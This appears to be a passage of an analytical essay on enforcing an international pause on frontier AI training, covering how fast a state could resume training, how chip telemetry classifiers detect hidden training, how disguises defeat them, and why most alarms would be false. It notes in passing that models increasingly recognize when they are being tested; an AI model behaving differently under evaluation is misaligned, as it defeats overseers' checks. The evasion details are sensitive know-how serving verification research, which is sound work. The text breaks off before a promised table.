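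Such a ban would lengthen rebuilding only if states could check that others obeyed it. Scher lists 28 possible measures and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find a secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which depend on people, through measures such as whistleblower programs. MIRI calls whistleblower protection an easy first step because it needs no new technology. The US securities regulator already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families.

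Known developers would face closer checks. Inspectors could interview researchers and work inside the companies full time, as the US nuclear regulator's inspectors have at power plants since 1978. Software could search a company's code for banned experiments and pass only suspicious cases to a human. Inspectors could examine every training run on a monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might develop a new algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit the algorithm, and inspectors would notice the unfamiliar method there.

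The hidden chips are a bigger problem. About half the new methods in two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. A hidden cluster could run AI models that do research, as well as experiments. On monitored chips, inspectors could scan what users ask and what models answer, or allow only approved models to run. Scher concedes that users could disguise their requests and that it is hard to prove a model can't do banned research.

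Replacing people with AI would also remove potential informants. Suppose each member of a secret project had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year would be 63 percent with 1,000 members, but 5 percent with 50 members and a large number of AI agents. Intensive surveillance of AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people, but inspectors can only monitor chips they have found.

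Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems plausible for companies, investors and academics. It is of little use for predicting how much work would continue under a government that has decided to cheat, because that government would protect its researchers from prosecution.

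### Scientific freedom and employment

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but argue that the training limit would not last otherwise. They cite existing American controls on nuclear research as a precedent. But such controls are hard to enforce. In 1979, the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere.

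Separating permitted research from banned research would be harder in AI than in weapons design. Research that makes a chatbot cheaper to run may also make a larger one cheaper to train, and Scher notes that the results of research are hard to predict. Inspectors would have to block some useful work or let through much of what the ban was meant to stop. Governments could also use their enforcement powers to watch or silence critics. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more, but this will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without an agreement.

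The employment objection is more manageable. Judging by the hiring figures, most jobs at AI companies probably do not depend on frontier research, and many researchers could move to evaluation, safety or narrow applications. Those who could not would lose careers and valuable shares, and a country outside the agreement might recruit them. Governments faced a similar danger when the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a center in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Governments could do the same for AI researchers. Even paying 10,000 people £2.3 million each would cost £23 billion a year, a few percent of what companies spend on AI chips and data centers.

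Such a program could offer research close to frontier training, which would appeal most to participants and make them easier to monitor, but would also keep their skills fresh for a breakout. Work in fields such as medicine or climate modeling would let those skills fade faster, but more participants might leave.

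## Working out how long a return to frontier training would take

Once an operator has the chips, the links between them and a capable team, it can work out the length of the main training run with one division:

run time = C / (N × P × u)

C is the total FLOP the run needs, N is the number of chips converted, and P is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s. The utilization, u, is the share of peak speed the chips achieve, which is less than 1 because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The main run is only part of the rebuilding time, and one of the shorter parts for a well-equipped operator.

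### The main run

About 16 million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit speed, were running at the end of 2025, assuming installation took three months. At 16-bit precision, which developers have used for most large runs, an H100 peaks at 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and a good team achieves about 40 percent of that. One percent of the chips, or 160,000, would perform 160,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take them 91 days.

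| Size of run (FLOP) | 1% converted (160,000) | 5% converted (800,000) | 25% converted (4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the level of MIRI's proposed ban | 4.4 hours | 53 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 × 10^26, the size of Grok 4's run | 91 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 10^28, 20 times larger | 1,830 days | 365 days | 73 days |

The formula works fairly well on a run with published details. According to Epoch AI, Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. On the roughly 16,000 H100s Meta used, that should have taken 68 days at 40 percent utilization. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours, or 78 days on that many chips, so its overall utilization was about 35 percent.

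Less experienced teams may get a much smaller share of their chips' peak speed. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent for two Chinese developers using the H800, which matches the H100's peak speed but has slower links between chips. At 15 percent, the 91-day run would take eight months. At the 11 percent that xAI reportedly once got, it would take 11 months.

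Training at 8-bit precision could shorten these times. Epoch AI understands that major laboratories now widely use it, and it doubles the H100's peak speed. If utilization stayed the same, every training time in the table would halve. The gain is usually smaller, because chips that calculate faster spend more of their time waiting for data.

### More chips and an uncertain target

Extending the sales trend gives about 39 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2026, and the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports would give about 42 million. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. For this purpose, 40 million is close enough.

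The current size of a frontier run is harder to establish. The largest in Epoch AI's records is still Grok 4's, from mid-2025. If frontier runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, but the figures published since are lower. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10^26, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. backslashN (2026) highlighted this statement in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, where another commenter pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

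Developers have found ways to improve models without larger runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated in 2025 that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if OpenAI had kept scaling up as it did between earlier versions. Epoch AI's estimate, which Rahman cites, is 6.6 × 10^25, almost the same as for GPT-4.5. The computation needed to regain the frontier could therefore be anywhere from 10^26 FLOP or less to several times 10^27. With 40 million H100-equivalents, the times are:

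| Size of run (FLOP) | 1% converted (400,000) | 5% converted (2 million) | 25% converted (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26, the ceiling for most 2026 Claude models | 7 days | 1.5 days | 7 hours |
| 5 × 10^26, the size of Grok 4's run | 37 days | 7 days | 1.5 days |
| 10^27, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's run | 73 days | 15 days | 3 days |
| 10^28, a possible next generation | 730 days | 146 days | 29 days |

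backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. The arithmetic supports this. A cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents, one-twentieth of 1 percent of the world's running chips, could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months. Inspectors who looked only for sites the size of Colossus would miss it.

Five percent of the world's chips equals about 7 percent of the chips in the United States, but about half of those in China if China has 10 percent of the world total. It equals nearly all of the chips that Chinese companies officially own. China could still complete a large training run, but it would have to give up far more of its commercial service than the United States would.

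### Why the shortest times are out of reach

The times for 25 percent of the chips are too short because training steps must run in order, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Extra chips can only process more text within each step. A larger batch (more text per step) makes each correction to the weights more reliable, so the model needs fewer steps to reach the same quality. But once the correction is already reliable, adding more text barely improves it.

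OpenAI researchers described this trade-off in 2018 with two equations:

number of steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

text processed = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

B is the batch size. S_min is the number of steps the model would need with very large batches, and E_min is the amount of text it would need with very small ones. At the critical batch size, B_crit, the run takes twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum text.

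Suppose the 18-day run in the first table, on 5 percent of the chips, already uses the critical batch size. Converting 25 percent gives the operator five times as many chips, which can process a batch five times as large in the same time. The number of steps falls from 2 to 1.2 times the minimum, so the run takes 11 days instead of the 4 that the simple formula gives. It also uses three times as much text and computation. Even with unlimited chips, it would take 9 days.

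Developers can ease this limit somewhat by starting with small batches and enlarging them during the run, because the critical batch size rises as the model improves. Larger runs can also make good use of larger batches, so a run of 10^28 FLOP can use more chips than one of 5 × 10^26. But adding more chips does not remove the time data takes to move through the chips and the links between them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), whose model Rahman extends to scattered sites, calculated that this delay begins to cut utilization significantly at around 10^28 FLOP if the run must finish in three months. A run of that size would therefore take longer than the 29 days in the second table.

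The chips are also spread across many sites. Ten million H100-equivalents is nearly three times the computing power planned for the largest site in Epoch AI's projections, Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. An operator would have to link many sites and accept some loss of efficiency. Converting 1 percent is much easier. Epoch AI projects that nine sites, eight in the United States and one in Malaysia, will each have at least 400,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and an operator could do the 73-day run at any one of them.

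A run the size of Grok 4's would therefore more realistically take at least a week or two, rather than the day and a half in the second table. Converting more than a few percent of the world's chips would save little time on a single run, although the operator could use the extra chips for experiments.

### From the decision to a working model

The rebuilding time also includes the work before and after the main run:

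rebuilding time = orders + conversion + experiments + main run + post-training and testing − overlap

"Orders" covers the time between a government's or company's decision and the start of technical work. Someone has to choose the sites, the people and the model to build, then give the instructions. A government that had planned in advance could do this in days, and such planning would not break a limit on training. If ministries or companies resisted, it could take months. Conversion then takes days to months, depending mainly on how well the servers are already linked.

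Experiments are harder to estimate because developers rarely disclose how much experimentation they do before a final training run. Denain and Wu calculated the amount for three companies, using Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI and the research computing spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They then estimated the cost of training each company's released models from the FLOP used, the chips' likely utilization and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

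| Developer | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The companies spent the rest on testing ideas at different scales, generating training data, and training models they never released. Because developers pay for chips by the hour, these shares of spending are also rough shares of chip time. If a program with 400,000 H100-equivalents divided its computing as MiniMax did, a 37-day final run would bring the total computing time to a little over five months, or to a year if it followed OpenAI's 2024 split.

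These figures are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. If Denain and Wu leave out the Hailuo models' training, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, though they consider that an underestimate because they could not remove the related experiments too. The shares also cover all of each company's research for a year, including work on models still far from release. They don't show how long any one model's experiments took.

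A program that repeats known work should need far fewer experiments. A company at the frontier has to test many ideas because it doesn't know which will work, while a follower can learn from publications and rumors, study the leading models' behavior, or train on their output. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it.

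A developer returning to training after a limit has better information than a follower because it kept its own code and logs. It still has to check that the old code gives the same results on the converted chips and adjust the settings for any change in hardware. This work might take one to three times as much chip time as the main run. Some of the tests can run at the same time, but others depend on earlier results, so extra chips help less here too.

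OpenAI's ratio is a better guide for a program meant to go beyond the old frontier. With 2 million H100-equivalents, a run of 10^28 FLOP would take 146 days, and experiments at that ratio would add nearly four years. To finish sooner, a government would have to convert more chips or choose its experiments better, perhaps with help from AI models.

Post-training can also take longer than its share of the computation suggests. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume a utilization of at most 20 percent. If post-training needs a fifth as much computation as the main run but reaches only 10 percent utilization, it takes four-fifths as long as a main run at 40 percent on the same chips. Its rounds also have to run in sequence, which limits how much time extra chips can save.

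The time needed for testing depends on how the model will be used. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of further work to make it safer and more reliable. A secret program with no customers could skip much of this work, but it would still need to test the model's abilities before relying on them, especially for military planning or for running other AI research.

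### How long a small program would keep training

An operator that can convert only a few chips may be willing to train for much longer. Under normal conditions, there is little point in a run that lasts for years, because a rival that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Epoch AI researchers turned this into a formula in 2022, and Rahman applies it to a training limit:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

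T is the length in years of the longest training run worth doing. g_H, g_S and g_I are the growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, the efficiency of training software and investment in training.

A developer wants the best model it can train by a fixed date and has to choose when to start. Starting T years before the date gives it T years of computing, but also commits it to older hardware and methods and a smaller budget. If g is the sum of the growth rates of hardware, methods and budget, the useful work done by the fixed date is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. If the developer starts earlier than that, it loses more from using outdated resources than it gains from the extra time.

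The formula needs continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Software that becomes three times as efficient each year has a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. Rahman's inputs work out as follows:

| | Growth factor today | Continuous rate | Growth factor under a limit | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.37 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
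| Software | 3 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Investment | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | 2.67 | | 0.49 |
| Longest useful run | | 4.5 months | | 740 days |

Directly entering the yearly percentages that apply under a limit, as 0.06, 0.5 and 0.03, would give about 620 days, which is four months too short.

Epoch AI has since argued that growth in investment matters less, because a developer can add new chips to a run that has already started. Leaving investment growth out of the calculation gives a run length of 8.6 months under present conditions, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Actual training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, and at that rate frontier runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027. Under a training limit, leaving out investment growth would hardly change the result, because Rahman assumes that investment would grow by only 3 percent a year.

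Software matters much more, making up about four-fifths of the total growth rate that Rahman assumes under a limit. The assumed 50 percent yearly improvement in software comes from correspondence with the people who drafted MIRI's agreement, not from measurement. The longest useful training run would be ten months if software kept improving threefold a year, and more than 11 years if a ban on research stopped software progress completely. Restricting research would therefore make it more attractive to cheat with a slow training run, because the run would no longer lose its value before it finished.

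A smaller cluster can be dangerous if its operator trains for longer. At 40 percent utilization, an operator needs about 107,000 H100-equivalents to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 4.5 months, but only about 20,000 to complete it in 740 days. One percent of the world's chips could complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in just under 740 days, although no developer would start a run that long today. Rahman expects the risk of discovery to push cheats toward shorter runs, so the formula sets an outer limit on run length for a small secret program. A government with plenty of chips would want to finish much sooner.

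### Low, middle and high estimates

The three cases below are all attempts to regain the old frontier with a main run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size reported for GPT-6 Astra. They use 16-bit arithmetic and assume 40 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide. The main-run times come from the formula, and the experiment times are multiples of them. The other times are judgments based on the conversion times and staff experience of existing developers.

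| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and utilization | 2 million at 40% | 800,000 at 30% | 800,000 at 15% |
| Orders | 7 days | 21 days | 60 days |
| Conversion | 14 days | 60 days | 180 days |
| Experiments | 15 days (equal to the main run) | 97 days (twice the main run) | 333 days (3.4 times the main run) |
| Main run | 15 days | 49 days | 97 days |
| Post-training and testing | 30 days | 75 days | 180 days |
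| Total | 81 days | 302 days | 850 days |

The total is just under 3 months in the low case, 10 months in the middle case and 28 months in the high case if each stage starts when the previous one ends. But a team could begin experiments on the first converted servers while technicians were still linking the others, which might save a month or two in the middle case and more in the high case.

The low case describes a leading American developer, or the US government working through one. Two million H100-equivalents is less than a third of what OpenAI would be using at the end of 2026 if its computing power grew fourfold this year. Computing for the experiments and the main run takes only 30 of the 81 days, so doubling the number of chips would save at most two weeks. The estimate depends most on the assumption that the sites are already suited to training and have experienced staff. If the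 sites needed three months of network work instead of two weeks, the total would almost double. The return could also take less than 81 days. A developer that kept its old weights could go straight to post-training and finish in about seven weeks, and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a new main run.

Even without those shortcuts, 81 days is less than the four months' notice that Finke recommends for a country leaving an agreement. The middle case would also fit within the 12 months' notice in MIRI's draft, so the longer notice would give little protection without the draft's rule that the departing country gives up its large clusters.

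In the middle case, a competent team has one of the world's largest sites but needs to improve its network. The total time depends most on the number of experiments. It would fall to about eight months if the experiments took only as much chip time as the main run, and rise to 22 months if the program needed as many as OpenAI's ratio implies. Better records of earlier runs should bring the program closer to the lower figure.

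The high case has the same chips but a team that has never trained a frontier model. It would also suit a country that had to use unfamiliar hardware. Its most important assumption is that the team never gets past 15 percent utilization, which makes the experiments and the main run take twice as long as at 30 percent. Experienced recruits or AI agents could help the team improve. At 30 percent, with the same number of experiments relative to the main run, the program would take 21 months instead of 28.

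## Spotting the conversion of commercial capacity to secret training

Rebuilding might take three months or more than two years, but other countries can use that time only if they notice the effort early. Early detection is hard because a commercial data center that switches to training keeps the same building, chips and owner. The evidence is in what the operator buys, how much computing capacity its customers lose and how its chips behave.

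Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish what a state can observe on its own, for instance with satellites and spies, from what it can learn only with the other side's cooperation. A state working alone can see in broad terms what another is investing in chips and power, but it can't reliably tell what the chips are computing. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious work.

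### Signs before, during and after training

| Stage | Sign | Who could see it | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Hiring of training specialists | Recruiters, rival companies, intelligence agencies | Hiring for small, permitted models |
| Before | Bulk orders for switches, cables and network cards | Suppliers, customs officers | A routine upgrade |
| Before | Large reservations of cloud capacity | Cloud companies, banks | A product launch |
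| During | Tighter usage limits, slower answers, withdrawn models | Customers, rival companies | An outage or a surge in demand |
| During | Higher chip rental prices | Brokers, renters | A general chip shortage |
| During | A different pattern of power use | The local utility, the grid operator | Large overnight jobs for business customers |
| During | Chip readings typical of training | The operator, the cloud company, inspectors with access | Approved training, or inference that works the chips in a similar way |
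| After | A model better than its known training explains | Users, testers, intelligence agencies | Better algorithms, or more computation per answer |

Early signs of conversion leave the most time to respond, but the fastest conversions would produce few of them. To be used for training, a site full of isolated inference servers would need roughly one fast network card per chip. Linking 100,000 chips would also take hundreds of thousands of optical transceivers, the parts that send data through fiber, and suppliers would notice an order that size. A mixed-use cluster already has this equipment, so its operator would not need to order any.

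Scher suggests that financial investigators could look for unusual hiring and chip rentals, but a developer that kept its staff and chips would not need to hire people or rent chips. A sudden drop in published research can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. This clue would be weaker in AI, because companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

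Customers might not notice a modest conversion. If OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in 2026, the company would have about 7 million H100-equivalents (by 8-bit speed) at the end of the year. Moving 400,000 of them to secret training would take up less than 6 percent of its capacity, or about two weeks of growth at that rate. A company growing that fast could divert new deliveries without cutting its service. Moving 2 million would take up three months of growth, which would be much harder to hide from customers and investors.

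Rental prices are a weak sign for the same reason. Taking 400,000 chips off the market would remove 1 percent of the world's supply, and ordinary swings in demand could easily hide the effect on prices. Prices would be a stronger sign in China, where a large run might need half the country's chips.

Converting a data center from inference to training changes its power use, because demand for inference rises and falls with users' working day, while a training run continues through the night. Training can also cause sudden swings in power use when thousands of chips pause together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. But a utility may see only the total for a campus that does many kinds of work, and batteries installed to protect the grid smooth out the swings.

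The last sign, an unexplained gain in capability, comes too late to stop the training. Inspectors could regularly test models for such gains, but Scher thinks the results could only justify further investigation. Researchers can't predict well how much ability a given amount of computation and data should produce, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Inspectors would also need access to the model, which whoever ran a secret program would not give them. Baker and colleagues point out that a secret model's economic, scientific or military effects might expose it, but possibly only after it had caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

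### Sites that nobody has declared

An operator could also move chips from a commercial site to a hidden one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data center that size can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. An image classifier cited in the paper found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

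Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Even a 10-megawatt site is hard to identify from power records, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines.

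The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. A site at that limit is still large enough to matter. At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law on frontier models, in just under ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried hard to conceal them.

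Satellites help much less when a data center is converted in place. They can show that Huawei's data center at Horinger exists and roughly how much heat it can remove. But the buildings would look the same after it switched to training, so detecting the switch requires measurements from inside.

### A test of chip telemetry

AI chips constantly report their own temperature, power draw and other readings, which are called telemetry. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether telemetry reveals training. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing down, including power draw, memory use and how busy the chip is. A company could share these readings without exposing a model's weights, data or code.

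The study covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models from four generations, about 117 chip-hours in total. Of these runs, 867 were training, and almost half of those were disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation.

Rahman and Tajdari divided the recordings into short windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, describing the level of the readings and their rhythm. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to tell training from everything else. They tested it only on runs it had not learned from. With 30-second windows, it was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others.

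The method works partly because training needs about three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same amount of text, and arithmetic takes energy. The classifier also has to use patterns over time, because the level of activity alone doesn't reliably distinguish training from inference. In a separate test of 286 innocent setups, nearly all of them inference, 35 percent had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

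Disguised training was harder to identify. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognize them. It identified every disguise it had been trained on. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one type at a time out of its training and measured its accuracy on that type. Accuracy averaged 95.2 percent, excluding the final round. The disguises in that round, the hardest in the study, exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked, and its accuracy on them was 43 to 87 percent.

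It did much better on servers where several chips trained together, identifying at least 99.6 percent of unfamiliar disguises. This is encouraging because a frontier run needs thousands of chips. But the largest server in the study had eight chips, all the chips were Nvidia's, and no test reproduced a commercial service answering many users at once. Inspectors would need to test it on real clusters, and on Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips, before they could rely on these rates.

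The results also assume that the readings are genuine, but an operator that controls a server's software could send inspectors false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for three protections: readings that the operator can't alter, a cryptographic signature that stops anyone from substituting or replaying them, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved version. Current chips may not be secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that fixing hardware flaws could mean replacing millions of chips.

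A separate power meter would provide a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's readings with those of a smart plug in 49 tests and found that the two usually rose and fell together. The plug also recorded extra power that some disguised runs used elsewhere in the computer, which the chip's own readings missed. Scher and Thiergart still expect that classifying a determined state's computing from measurements such as power use would be difficult. They think brief access to the code would make it more feasible, because inspectors could then collect correctly labeled examples from the site itself.

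Even a perfect classifier would miss much of a secret reinforcement learning program, because generating attempts at tasks is inference.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 clusters, and five of them are secretly training. The inspectors take one reading from each cluster, with the same error rates as in the study:

| | Clusters | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
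| Violators | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Innocent | 9,995 | 306 | 9,689 |

The inspectors would have about 311 alarms, of which only five would be real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (d × v) / (d × v + f × (1 − v))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and v is the share of clusters violating the limit. With d = 0.989, f = 0.0306 and v = 0.0005, 1.6 percent of alarms are real, or one in 63. Violators are so rare that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent.

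This example treats each cluster as giving one reading, but the study's rates apply to 30-second windows, and a single chip produces 120 of those an hour. If one suspicious window were enough to raise an alarm and errors occurred at random, about 98 percent of innocent clusters would set off a false alarm within the first hour. Inspectors would therefore have to combine many readings before acting.

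They would also have to compare each alarm with what the operator had declared. MIRI's draft agreement permits smaller training runs, so the classifier could correctly detect training that the operator was allowed to do.

### When more readings help

If errors occur at random, repeated readings quickly remove most false alarms:

| Inspectors flag a cluster if | Violators flagged, out of 5 | Innocent clusters flagged, out of 9,995 |
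|---|---|---|
| One reading looks like training | 4.9 | 306 |
| Two out of two do | 4.9 | 9 |
| Three out of three do | 4.8 | 0.3 |

But many errors would recur, because a company whose lawful service resembles training will probably look just as suspicious the next time it is measured. If the classifier always misclassified 1 percent of innocent clusters for this reason, about 100 would stay on the list however often the inspectors measured them. Someone would have to investigate each one and retrain the classifier to recognize its work.

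Requiring every reading to agree would also help a well-disguised violator. If the classifier caught such a violator only 43 percent of the time, requiring three positive readings in a row would catch it 8 percent of the time. Counting the readings that look like training works better. Out of 100 readings, an innocent cluster would average three and the disguised violator 43, so inspectors could investigate any cluster with more than 20. This again depends on errors being random, because more readings would not expose a disguise that fooled the classifier every time.

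A different kind of measurement can catch errors that repeating the same one can't. Inspectors could also measure network traffic, because training sends far more data between servers than inference does. If a traffic monitor wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent clusters, and its errors were independent of the classifier's, counting only the clusters flagged by both would cut the 306 false alarms to about 15.

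The benefit shrinks when the same event triggers both signs. An approved training run would raise power use and network traffic together. A chip shortage could push up rental prices, slow services and prompt companies to reserve cloud capacity early, so three of the signs in the first table might have one innocent cause. Signs can also fail together when there is a real violation, because a government might be able to falsify telemetry, instruct the local utility and silence the staff. The strongest combinations come from sources outside that government's control, such as a foreign supplier's sales records and an informant who has left the country.

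### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide inspectors' work into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that companies report their computing truthfully, that the reported work is allowed, that known clusters do no unreported work and that no large clusters are hidden. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
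|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they compute | Operators or suppliers may break the security |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
| Analog sensors | Meters check whether power use and other physical signals match the declared work, and inspectors rerun parts of it | Estimates are imprecise, and some methods are unfinished |
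| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The three layers that depend on people could start soon because governments already use all three in other fields. The technical layers need more research and testing. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to gather evidence from the data moving in and out of a cluster, but it does not solve the problem of undeclared chips.

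Baker and colleagues treat workload classification, the kind of method that Rahman and Tajdari tested, as a supplement to these layers. It can distinguish training from inference, but it can't show which model an operator trained or whether the run was allowed. Satellite images and financial audits are also supplements because a capable violator could evade them, though doing so can expose it to other layers. A state that built a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have done such projects, and someone there could report it.

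Extra layers of detection help only if they cover the route a violator would choose. Suppose inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching unreported work at known sites but a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site. A violator that could do either would use a hidden site, so the system would catch it about 30 percent of the time.

People are more likely to expose a hidden site than a conversion in place. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about each kind of violation. At a known site, those people include the researchers, the officials who gave the orders, the staff who manage the cluster and anyone who helped deceive the inspectors. A hidden site would also involve construction workers, suppliers, maintenance crews, and purchasing and contract staff. A government converting a site it already controls could do without most of these extra people.

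### Tracking chips, rewarding informants and inspecting sites

Rahman rates several ways to catch a developer that spreads secret training over many small sites. The ratings are judgments, not test results:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
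| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Capping internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the last two. The low rating for traffic monitoring is reasonable because each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed only about as much bandwidth as a high-resolution video stream. A single large converted site might send no training data over the internet.

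Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors can follow each chip from the factory, and a chip count still works if the owner spreads the chips across many buildings. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) likewise relies on finding most of the world's chips when an agreement begins. It also changes MIRI's draft to require registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI expects this to nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model on small clusters, though Rahman's later paper puts the increase at about 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

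These measures are less effective against a conversion in place. A registry shows where the chips are, which doesn't change. Financial investigators can look for secret purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but a government that takes over its own companies' chips doesn't need to buy any. On-site inspectors, protected telemetry and informants therefore matter more for this kind of violation than Rahman's ranking suggests.

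Inspectors would have to choose their targets carefully. Rahman cites the New START nuclear treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. At that rate, one country would need about 17 years to visit all 311 clusters in the false-alarm example. Depending on visits is also risky because they can stop, as New START inspections did in March 2020 during the pandemic, and they never resumed under that treaty.

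### From an alarm to a decision

Most alarms would not justify sanctions or an attack. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then, if necessary, investigating the suspicious site. Inspectors could then ask for more intrusive access, including to code that they would not normally see. In an extreme case, they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters while they investigate. The other parties could also impose a partial penalty for an ambiguous violation to deter a country from committing a series of them.

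A pause gives inspectors time without requiring proof, but it would also harm innocent operators. If the 10,000 clusters in the example shared 40 million H100-equivalents (by 8-bit speed), they would average 4,000 each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, pausing the 306 innocent clusters for two weeks would idle about $1 billion worth of chip time, and their customers would lose service. Operators would not accept frequent pauses. Inspectors would need to shorten the list first, which would use some of the time the pause is meant to save.

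The time left depends on which sign first convinces people. The table applies the low, middle and high estimates for regaining the old frontier, which total 81, 302 and 850 days, and assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends:

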